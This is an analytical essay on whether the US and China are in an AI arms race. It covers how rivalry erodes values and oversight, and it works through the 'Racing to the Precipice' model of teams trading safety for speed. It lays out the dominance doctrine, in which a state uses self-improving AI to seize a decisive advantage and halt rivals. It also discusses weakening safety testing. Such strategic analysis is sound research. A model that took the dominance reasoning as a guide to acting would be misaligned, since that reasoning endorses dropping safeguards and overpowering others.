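# The US-China AI Race and Its Effects on Values, Oversight and Markets

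## What an AI arms race is, and whether the United States and China are in one

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work that used to need human thought, such as translating text, writing software or spotting a vehicle in drone video. The United States and China lead the world in building them. In 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Since then American officials, executives and scholars have often described the two countries as racing, and many call it an arms race.

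A government that fears lasting domination by a rival has a reason to drop whatever slows it down, and privacy rules, court review and safety testing all slow things down. Would an AI race change what the two societies protect and how they check power? Three claims bear on the answer:

- Rivalry makes states give up values in exchange for an advantage that does not last.
- Military advantage rests on a few pivotal technologies, and a state can acquire them without remaking its society.
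- Competition for economic growth draws the state into markets.

The claims have different implications. If a few technologies are enough for military strength, a race could leave most of social life unchanged. But all of the claims assume that the contest is intense enough to force governments to act, and some people who study the two countries doubt that American leaders are right about the nature of the contest.

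In this debate, values are the things a society protects even if that means giving up some power or wealth, such as privacy, free speech or human control over killing. Oversight means the laws, courts, legislatures, regulators, auditors and internal rules that can check those who build or use AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

### Arms races, markets and finish lines

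An arms race is a build-up in which two or more rivals each speed up mainly in response to the others. The classic cases are the British and German navies before the First World War and the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals during the Cold War. The motive matters most, so a navy that replaces its ships because they have rusted is not racing, even if its neighbour is doing the same. Neither is a state that buys AI because the technology has become cheap and useful.

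Behind an arms race there is often a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind, even if neither wants a fight. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) takes an example from Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence. If a rival handed its battlefield decisions to machines that decided faster than people, though sometimes worse, American commanders would feel pressed to follow. Both armies could end up with less control over the fighting and no advantage over each other. Neither side has to spend an unusual amount of money for this to happen, so a security dilemma can exist without an arms race in the usual sense. The political scientist Charles Glaser has argued that arming is sometimes the rational choice even when the rival will arm in return.

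Commercial rivalry can look like an arms race from the outside, because companies also speed up when their competitors do. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, distinguishes the two by motive. It argues that the leading AI companies are driven by profit and are not building weapons, and that revenue and market share are the best measures of who is ahead. OpenAI may hurry to release a model before Google does for reasons that have nothing to do with China. Commercial and military AI now overlap, though. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that American planners used a system running on Claude, a commercial model from Anthropic, to help select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026.

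The race to a single finish line is a different idea again, and it accounts for much of the urgency in Washington. The finish line is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, or superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any person. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the reasoning behind it the dominance doctrine and lay it out in steps:

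1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, so progress speeds up sharply.
2. The leader's systems improve faster than anyone else's, and a lead of a few months widens instead of closing.
3. The leader turns those systems to weapons, cyberattack and missile defence until it holds a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.
4. It can then stop every other AI programme, by threat or by force.

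The doctrine also takes for granted that the people who build a superintelligence will be able to control it.

In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing in the space race. Rivals soon copy whatever the leader discovers, they argue, and a state could make its lead permanent only by conquering or crippling the other side. They accept that self-improving AI is a possible exception, but respond that returns to research usually diminish and that hardware, industrial capacity and electricity would hold back even a system that could improve itself. Nobody can settle this yet, but it matters a great deal, because anyone who expects runaway self-improvement has grounds to value a lead of months very highly, while those who expect bottlenecks will see a competitive industry.

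### The American side

The best evidence for a race comes from the people who would take part in it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes that recommendation alongside President Trump's declaration, reported by the *New York Times* in September 2026, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and said in the opening sentence that the United States was in a race for global dominance. In a clip that introduces Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race."

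Both parties use this language. Along with the Republican statements, Arbel and Tokson cite a warning from Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, that a country behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere. They also quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered AI into a range of military systems, arguing that "speed wins".

The same officials disagree about what winning would mean. Some mean achieving AGI. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, was describing market share when he said it meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares the economic version to a race to secure oil rather than a race to build nuclear weapons. Pascal and Hwang (2019) had already complained in *Artificial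 Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race* that machine learning is a bundle of methods with hundreds of uses, and that nobody had explained what it would mean for a country to win at it.

*Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a fuller argument that the race is real. It holds that both governments regard AI as potentially decisive for military advantage and that the competition is "unavoidably already underway". It also argues that the United States should seek decisive technical superiority because, if China will not cooperate, near-equality between the two powers would set off a race to the bottom in norms for autonomous weapons, surveillance and genetic engineering. Späth also thinks the contest between these two countries is "genuinely first-past-the-post", although he finds that open models regularly catch up with the frontier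 within months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of one winner.

All this shows what one side believes, or at least finds it useful to say, but an arms race requires two sides, each speeding up because of the other.

### Whether military spending fits the term

Scharre tests the term "arms race" against a strict definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. Under this definition, the military spending of two or more states must grow abnormally fast at the same time. The states must have roughly comparable power and closely entangled foreign policies, and the growth must come from their rivalry rather than domestic forces. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, to be normal. In an arms race, it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25.

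The United States and China arguably meet the conditions about power and entanglement, but they do not meet the one about money. Scharre cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 per cent of a budget of more than $700 billion. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 per cent. Private companies invest far more, but counting their spending would weaken the case for calling the race an arms race, because most of it does not go into weapons.

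The figures are rough. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, puts the Pentagon's AI request at only about $800 million in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024. That is growth of some 30 per cent a year, which would easily pass Wallace's threshold if it applied to one line of the budget, but he meant the whole budget. His test therefore seems poorly suited to AI. Had the Pentagon tripled the $5 billion in a single year, its total budget would have grown by less than 1.5 per cent, so two armies could push each other to automate with little change in their total spending. Scharre more or less concedes this when he says that "security dilemma" describes the military competition much better. He also stresses that AI is a general-purpose technology, whose benefits come from many uses across an economy, as electricity's did, and he expects the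 larger long-term gains to come from civilian use.

### What China's plans aim at

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has studied talk of an AI race since *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018), disputes that China is in the finish-line version of the race. He thinks it plausible that AI could one day let a leader lock in its lead, but he calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". An essay in The Wire China likewise calls the idea of an escalating race to AGI between the two countries "a powerful, yet misleading narrative", though it grants that the leading AI companies take the goal seriously and are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

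China's published plans mostly support his view. Its main blueprint, the "AI Plus" initiative, is modelled on the "Internet Plus" programme of 2015 and aims to spread AI applications across industries. According to Transformer, the text does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to lift the economy and cope with an ageing, shrinking population. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 does mention AGI, in a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". In the *People's Daily*, the country's top planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

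Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They say Washington has not raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its own controls on chip exports. They also do not see China talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it meant to reach superintelligence first. That qualification matters, because a secret programme would leave China's published plans unchanged. Better evidence is that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for any serious state-led push to AGI.

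China is still competing with the United States in AI. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks with government officials, set out a plan for this in *China's AI Strategy*, a September 2025 essay available in English. He likens the American pursuit of AGI to a Daoist's quest for immortality, and contrasts it with China's practical "AI plus" path. He wants China to release open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and to sell AI cheaply to developing countries. He says it should win them over with subsidies, diplomatic pressure and a "land-grabbing" mentality, even at a loss. He describes this with Mao's phrase "encircling the cities from the countryside". The essay is not state policy, but it shows that a well-connected Chinese author can reject the race to AGI and still want to beat the United States. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*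 also describes more than one contest. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, lists the others as efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI with physical machinery.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through its society, but objects that China "has by no means de-emphasized" AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing it, though their investment is a fraction of the American companies'. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI at all, and think that an AGI will need a body.

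How long this restraint lasts may depend on its cause. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is the main reason, the restraint is partly a result of scarcity, and so of American export controls, and it could fade as chips become easier to get. If the main reason is that Chinese leaders think of AI as they think of electricity, it should last longer. The published plans are consistent with both explanations.

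### Who promoted the race story

Wallace excluded build-ups that come from domestic forces, and this is awkward for the arms-race label, because American companies supplied a good deal of the pressure to hurry. Transformer traces how they used China against regulation:

- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg faced the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He said that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.
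- In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025 the American Edge Project, a lobbying group with funding from Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race, while its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.
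- OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data.

AI companies also have a commercial interest in the idea of an arms race. Transformer repeats a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the way arms-race rhetoric combines economic and security goals as a critical asset for American AI firms, because it brings them government patronage.

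Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race. Anthropic has asked for tighter limits on chip sales so that China does not build powerful AI first, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Companies can use the idea of a race to support whatever policy they already wanted, so it is probably not what persuaded either of them.

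The Transformer article is based on a forthcoming paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and Rendall and colleagues rely on the same research, so the three sources are not independent evidence that the race story is mainly American. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), paid for some of the think-tank work that shaped the Biden administration's China policy. However, the testimony, advertisements and filings are public, so readers can check them directly.

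### Interested parties can still be right

Even if every company on that list acted from self-interest, the story could still be true. Transformer accepts that some who tell it are true believers with legitimate concerns. The critic Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, grants that the competition and its risks are real, and says only that key parts of the narrative need a closer look. Lobbying is a reason to check the story against Chinese behaviour. That behaviour fits the claim of a commercial and diplomatic rivalry well, but so far it does not fit the claim of a state-led sprint to superintelligence.

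The story of an AI arms race could also come true because people act on it. Arbel and Tokson describe a cycle in which each country sees the other's investment as a sign of aggressive intent and invests in response, which gives both more evidence that they are in a race. Part of this has already happened. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American technology controls drive a cornered China to seek leverage of its own, possibly even over Taiwan. Rhetoric has effects too. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant said the first line of the American AI Action Plan had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

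Beijing has not yet decided to treat superintelligence as the goal, which is the one step still missing from an arms race. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to make that decision if the race narrative takes hold, and they note an NBC News report of October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. "Arms race" is therefore a poor description of what the two states are doing now, but it is fair to warn that they could end up in one.

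American safeguards may weaken even without that step. Hegseth, whom Arbel and Tokson quote, told the armed forces to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. He gave that instruction because he expected a race, and he would have given it even if that expectation was wrong.

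## How competition between states can remove values that no one chose to give up

Pete Hegseth's instruction to accept imperfect alignment was a decision, and a later defence secretary can reverse it. But a society can also lose something it values without anyone deciding to give it up. If a rival that does without it grows stronger, the society has to copy the rival or give way to it, even if nobody on either side wants that result.

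The argument has five steps:

1. A new technology or way of organising gives wealth or military strength to any state that uses it fully.
2. Full use conflicts with something people value. Weapons that fire without waiting for an officer, for instance, conflict with human control over killing.
3. One state adopts the practice anyway, perhaps because its people care less about that value.
4. That state gains on its rivals, which either adopt the practice too or lose territory, trade and influence.
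5. After enough rounds nearly every state that still counts has the practice, and the value survives only where it costs little.

For competition to remove a value, holding that value must make a state less powerful, and the difference in power must affect the state's survival or influence. The pressure must also last long enough to remove the value, without anything stopping the competition first.

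In 2015, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, turned this reasoning into a theory of history called military-economic adaptationism. It holds that military and economic competition pushes societies towards whatever technologies and institutions give them an advantage. Dafoe was arguing with historians and sociologists who had studied inventors and users closely and concluded that people rather than machines decide what happens. A well-known saying on their side was that technology "merely opens the door" and does not force anyone to do anything. Dafoe replied that competition then "forces us through", a point he repeated in a 2025 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

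Dafoe thinks both camps can be right, depending on the scale. In his analogy, scientists who study how wind and thrown stones make waves would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who noticed that the tide follows the Moon, even if the colleague could not yet explain why. Adaptationism, like the study of tides, concerns the larger scale, so it is a poor guide to what a ministry will do next year and a better one to which kinds of state will exist in a century. It also applies only where a way of life has to compete. A small community can live as it likes until it needs outside resources or a stronger neighbour wants its land. Dafoe adds that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, which weakens the pressure, although the claim that a country is falling behind an adversary still influences domestic politics almost everywhere.

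One of his examples shows how hard it can be to tell whether competition between states caused a change. Following the historian Thomas Hughes, he says that Britain long kept power stations under local control, which suited its idea of democracy, until the cost became excessive around the Second World War and it adopted a national grid. But in 1926 Parliament set up the body that built the grid, and much of the grid was running by the mid-1930s. A country with no enemies would also want cheaper electricity, so the change may have had little to do with rivalry between states.

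### Farmers and foragers

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one that competition brings about and almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of farming. Farmland feeds more people than the same area of hunting ground, so farming societies grew larger than foraging bands and tended to win when the two fought over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Over thousands of years nearly everyone came to live by farming, although the early farmers were worse fed and sicker than the foragers. People at the time had no way to decide collectively against the change.

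In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi admits that no early farmer left a written account of taking up farming reluctantly, and he offers the story only as a plausible big-picture account. His definition depends on whether anyone was able to choose the outcome, not on whether the outcome was bad. If farming had been the better life, it would still be unchosen, but it would no longer show competition destroying something people valued. The example therefore depends on the evidence that early farmers had poor health.

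Assadi counts an outcome as chosen if the leading powers would have accepted it in a bargain at the outset, even a bargain that left all of them partly dissatisfied. By this definition, if the United States and China would both have expanded surveillance with no rival to worry about, competition did not cause the resulting loss of privacy, even if officials in each country blamed the other. To show that competition caused a loss, one has to find a value that a government would have kept if its rival had kept it too.

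Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the lasting loss of something valued because those who keep it lose out to those who do not. Assadi thinks it could amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent and drastic reduction in what humanity could achieve. A future could qualify by being far worse than it might have been, even if it were still better than nothing. He leaves open how good or bad a future shaped by evolutionary processes would be, and points out that such processes largely produced today's world, which contains many good things. He also thinks that a world government, strong agreements between states or very strong defences could each prevent such a future.

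### Selection, copying and sacrifice

In selection, the groups that hold a value shrink or disappear, as the foraging bands did, without anyone having to change their mind. Modern states seldom disappear, so they are more likely to lose values by copying each other. A government sees a rival gain from some practice and adopts it, and the same people then live under different institutions.

Governments can also copy their rivals before losing to them. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", a term he takes from a historian of aviation. Engineers test aeroplane designs in a wind tunnel instead of building each one to see whether it crashes, and military planners use war games in much the same way. This avoids a great deal of suffering if the planners understand the world they are modelling. If they do not, a government may give up a value for an advantage that does not exist. Dafoe concedes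 that vicarious selection makes his theory hard to test, because once people have internalised a threat, an observer can just as easily attribute their behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or of military greatness.

In a deliberate sacrifice, by contrast, a government knowingly gives up a value, for example by cutting safety testing to get ahead, and its citizens can blame it for that. The line between this and copying is blurred, because a state that copies also makes a decision, but the consequences of refusing help separate them. Leaders chose the loss if their state could have refused without much harm. If refusing would have harmed it badly, and its rival was in the same position, then neither state chose the outcome in any useful sense.

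Assadi's deeper worry is that competition changes what the competitors want as well as what they do. If two armies hand targeting over to machines but their officers still want people to decide, a treaty could bring the people back. But people who grew up under constant monitoring might stop minding it, and then nobody would be left to ask for privacy. They would probably approve of their world if asked, since many arrangements work better when the people inside them like them, so Assadi judges an outcome by the preferences people had before the competition began. His most speculative case is a world of digital minds, where competition would favour whichever copies worked hardest, and minds might even lose conscious experience if it did not help them work.

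Values also change without competition, because people die and their successors disagree with them. A survey showing that young Americans or young Chinese care less about privacy than their parents did would therefore be evidence of value erosion only if it also showed that rivalry contributed to the change.

### What the historical data show

The longest record of societies adopting each other's innovations concerns weapons. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) records which of 46 military technologies were present in 373 societies, covering metals, missiles, hand weapons, armour, animals and fortifications. The societies come from 35 regions and span almost 10,000 years, ending with the Industrial Revolution. World population, iron-working, horse riding and closeness to the Silk Routes that joined eastern and western Eurasia predicted changes in a region's overall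 level of military technology. A state's own population, territory and sophistication of government played no major role.

A society's place in the wider world thus mattered more than its size or how well it governed itself, which is roughly what one would expect from adaptationism. Turchin and colleagues hold that once a weapon had proved effective, nearby societies felt an existential pressure to adopt it. According to one theory they discuss, mounted archers from the steppe pushed the farming states to the south, over several centuries, to acquire cavalry and better defences. But both news and enemies travelled along trade routes, so a society's closeness to one doesn't show whether it adopted a weapon out of fear of a rival or through ordinary learning. The data also record only what societies acquired, not what they gave up for it.

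Helen Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, come closer to isolating the effect of competition. They start by observing that new technology usually faces domestic opposition. In their model, a government decides how far to support a technology, while established firms lobby against it and consumers lobby for it. The country then has a probability *p* of entering a dispute with a foreign state. The foreign state's strength can lie anywhere in a range of half-width *γ*. Both states escalate if they are closely matched; otherwise the weaker one backs down. Milner and Solstad define the competitiveness of the international system as *τ* = *p*/*γ*, so it rises when disputes become more likely or states become more equal in strength.

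A higher *τ* raises government support for the technology because the government has more to lose from backwardness, and because the firms, which also suffer if their country loses, soften their opposition. Defenders of a value could react similarly. Members of civil-liberties groups live in the country whose government they lobby, so a serious foreign threat may persuade some of them to stop resisting.

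To test the model, Milner and Solstad followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, across nearly 170 countries between 1820 and 2008. They measured how unevenly states shared the world's population, military resources and industry, and took a more even spread to mean more competition. When power was one standard deviation less concentrated than average, the use of new technologies per head grew by 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26, or about 31 per cent faster. Past changes in the concentration of power helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. The effect was about a fifth larger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which do little to help a state against a foreign threat.

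Swedish railways illustrate the mechanism. For more than 25 years, the Swedish parliament debated and rejected state funding for them. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853. Sweden's leaders were not at first worried about a direct attack, but they saw that the European order was breaking down, and parliament soon approved large public investments in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, railways were taking almost 15 per cent of government revenue, despite objections from large landowners who feared that industry would weaken their political position. Sweden copied other states because it perceived a threat, and the change took a few years, whereas the displacement of foragers took millennia.

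The statistical result is less secure than its 82,000 observations suggest. The concentration of power has a single value each year for the whole world, so there are effectively only 188 data points, each much like the one before. The relationship still holds when tested on those yearly data points. The bigger limitation is that Milner and Solstad counted machines, and a country can build railways faster without giving up any of its values.

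Their work also does not clearly predict intense competitive pressure when only two states dominate. They associate competition with power spread over many states, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union, which together dominated a highly concentrated system, cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology. China's rise towards equality with the United States makes power less concentrated than it would be with one dominant state, but more concentrated than it would be with five or six.

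### Values that make a state stronger

Competition between states does not threaten values that make a state more powerful. Open science lets researchers check and build on one another's results, and the rule of law encourages people to invest because courts will protect what they own. Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted new technologies faster as they became more democratic, although the balance of power had a larger effect. They also mention that the Renaissance began among fiercely competing city-states in northern Italy, and that historians often call China's Warring States period (475 to 221 BC) its most innovative. They did not test these examples, but both suggest that rivalry can produce things people value as well as destroy them.

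This objection defeats any claim that competition works against liberal values as such, but it protects particular values less well than it seems to. First, selection works on relative power, and open science may help a rival as much as the country that practises it. An American laboratory that publishes its methods makes the world richer without putting the United States further ahead of China. Second, parts of the same value can affect a state's power differently. Courts that enforce contracts add to a state's wealth, but the same courts may reduce its military strength when they halt a weapons programme or forbid data collection. A government under pressure could keep the rule of law in commerce and drop the rest.

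### Why rich states keep costly practices

Wealthy countries do many things that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi's example is nuclear power, which many governments restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. As a result, they have less energy and more pollution. He knows that some readers will dispute this example but expects that most can think of their own.

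His explanation borrows the economist Robin Hanson's idea of a "dreamtime", a period in which economies grow much faster than populations, so that people live far above subsistence and can survive despite mistaken beliefs and habits that use up resources. A fisherman close to starvation, by contrast, must soon correct a mistaken belief about where the fish are or die. Assadi suspects that the dreamtime will end when technology nears its physical limits and population catches up with income. He may be right, but his argument concerns the very long run and is little help in predicting what Washington or Beijing will do in the next thirty years.

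States will bear a cost like more expensive electricity more or less indefinitely because it does not expose them to conquest. This is a better explanation than wealth alone, since a rich state can still fall behind a richer one. Nuclear weapons let a state fall further behind without risking conquest. Assadi observes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither needs to match the other's growth to avoid invasion. They can still lose markets, allies and a say in international rules, and governments care about those things. But it is easier to argue that a value is worth some loss of influence than that it is worth losing the country.

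Practices that hold a state back also last longer when its rivals share them. Countries with very different political systems have similar rules on human cloning, for example, and a restriction that everyone follows gives nobody an advantage.

### Societies that held out

Maas, who writes about the history of technology and the future of AI, thinks people who stress competition are too quick to dismiss inconvenient cases from the distant past. In *No True Scotland*, he accepts that competition between societies can play a large role but warns of survivorship bias, in which we see the states that lasted and conclude that their technology saved them. Many well-equipped states fell to rivals that lacked their technology, as some did to the Sea Peoples at the end of the Bronze Age. Complex supply chains could also leave a state more exposed to ecological shocks. Peoples without a central bureaucracy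 often prospered alongside empires, and Cahokia, in what is now Illinois, became a complex and dominant society without writing.

Some of these cases are stronger evidence against adaptationism than others. Cahokia had no writing, but there is no sign that its people knew of writing and rejected it. Its example is therefore evidence that a society could be powerful without a useful technology, but not that it could resist adopting one. Japan is closer to a case of resistance, since by Dafoe's account its rulers suppressed gun-making for about two centuries before American warships arrived.

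Japan did have to change in the end, as defenders of adaptationism will reply. But no case could count against the theory if a value's survival only means that the pressure has not arrived yet, and its disappearance means that it has. To make the theory testable, its defenders have to state in advance how large a disadvantage is and how long a state can bear it. Two centuries is also about eight generations, and people who want to protect privacy or human control over weapons would be very happy with a delay of that length.

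### How long selection takes

Arithmetic gives a rough idea of the speed. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one of them keeps a value that costs it a percentage point of growth, so that it grows by 3 per cent a year and its rival by 4. Each year the rival's relative size rises by a factor of 1.04/1.03, or just under 1 per cent. The time it takes to double is

ln 2 ÷ ln(1.04/1.03) ≈ 72 years.

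If AI speeds up growth to 20 per cent a year for the state that keeps the value and 30 per cent for the one that drops it, the same formula, with 1.30/1.20 in place of 1.04/1.03, gives about 9 years. That is a little more than two American presidential terms, so a country has much less time to notice the gap and reconsider than it would over 72 years, in which its leaders and technology will change many times.

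But faster growth alone does not shorten the time. What matters is the gap between the growth rates, and the example assumes that the gap widens from one point to ten:

| Growth of the state that keeps the value | Growth of its rival | Years until the rival's relative size doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 72 |
| 29% | 30% | 90 |
| 22.5% | 30% | 12 |
| 20% | 30% | 9 |

If the value still reduced growth by only one percentage point once growth had reached 30 per cent, selection would be slower than it is today. If it reduced growth by a quarter, as it does in the 3 and 4 per cent case, the rival's economy would double relative to the other state's in about 12 years. So the speed of selection depends on which activities the value restricts. Growth of 30 per cent a year would presumably require machines to do nearly all the work. A rule that a person must approve every important step could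 then hold much of the economy to human speed, while a ban on facial recognition in public places would hardly affect growth.

The calculation also bears on Assadi's point that technology has so far changed too fast for selection to run its full course. Practices that suit one level of technology don't have time to spread before the next level makes different practices useful. This objection is strong over 72 years but looks weaker over nine. However, AI powerful enough to produce such growth would also speed up technological change, which would partly offset the effect of the shorter period. The values most at risk would be those that put a state at a disadvantage under almost any technology. These probably include waiting for a human decision, but not a specific rule about one kind of data.

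The example leaves out three things. Relative size is not the same as power, as the North Korean case shows. A slower state can often copy its rival's inventions without copying the practice that produced them. And protecting many values shrinks an economy once rather than slowing its growth. If a privacy law makes an economy 5 per cent smaller, the gap stays at 5 per cent rather than compounding.

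The high growth rates are speculative. Assadi reports that growth economists are much more reluctant than futurists to predict an explosion in growth, and he accepts that an acceleration might reach many countries at nearly the same time. He takes an uneven acceleration seriously because the Industrial Revolution began in Britain and raised its share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15. He suggests that a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15 per cent, which is roughly his figure for the United States and for China, to 95. That looks too high. If such a country's output grew relative to the rest of the world's by the same factor as Britain's did, its share would reach about 75 per cent. Either share would put every other state at its mercy unless nuclear weapons protected them.

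Some values take time to uphold, and faster economic growth makes that delay a bigger disadvantage. Suppose a safeguard holds a country one year behind its rival and has no other drawback. The rival's economy will always be 4 per cent larger if both grow by 4 per cent a year, and 30 per cent larger if both grow by 30 per cent. The main drawback of testing a frontier model before release is delay, so testing would become a bigger sacrifice as growth sped up, even if the tests took no longer.

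## Giving up safeguards for a temporary lead

A government or company that thinks safety testing takes too long can drop the tests. It usually expects to gain a few months' lead over a rival by doing so. But the rival can drop its tests too, and then neither side has gained anything.

### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

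The spread of capability, μ, determines how much a team can gain by skipping precautions. When μ = 1, a team with no capability and no precautions would tie with the most capable possible team if that team took every precaution. When μ = 10, skipping every precaution makes little difference to who wins.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. If *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

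Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All *n* teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find the level at which nobody wants to change, let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has.
2. Winning is worth *s* to it, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the cut gains it ε*se*/μ.
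3. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins. That costs it ε/*n*.
4. The team has no reason to change when the gain equals the cost, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*ne*).

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Adding rivals reduces safety because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer the consequences of its own carelessness.

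With μ = 1, two full enemies (*e* = 1) each choose a safety level of 0.5, five full enemies each choose 0.2, and two half-enemies (*e* = 0.5) each choose 1. These values match the published solution, in which the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*ne*) when μ is less than *ne* and zero otherwise.

When the two full enemies both cut safety, each still wins half the time, as it would if both had stayed completely safe. But half of all races now end in disaster, so each team's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Neither team can fix this alone, because if one returned to complete safety while the other stayed at a safety level of 0.5, it would win only one race in eight and its expected payoff would fall to 0.125.

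Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
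| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes every one of these races more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak has more reason to take risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its margin over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to *s* − Δ. It prefers to lose as long as *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), so the leader can set its safety to at most Δ/*e* without being overtaken. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a margin of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3, and in a near tie it takes almost no precautions.

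Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view of uncertainty in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers. She argues that the danger comes largely from a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when governments are more likely to miscalculate, so faster development could improve stability. The two arguments are about different dangers, since nobody in the model can start a war. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is driving people to cut corners, which is the danger in the model.

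### Where two states differ from two teams

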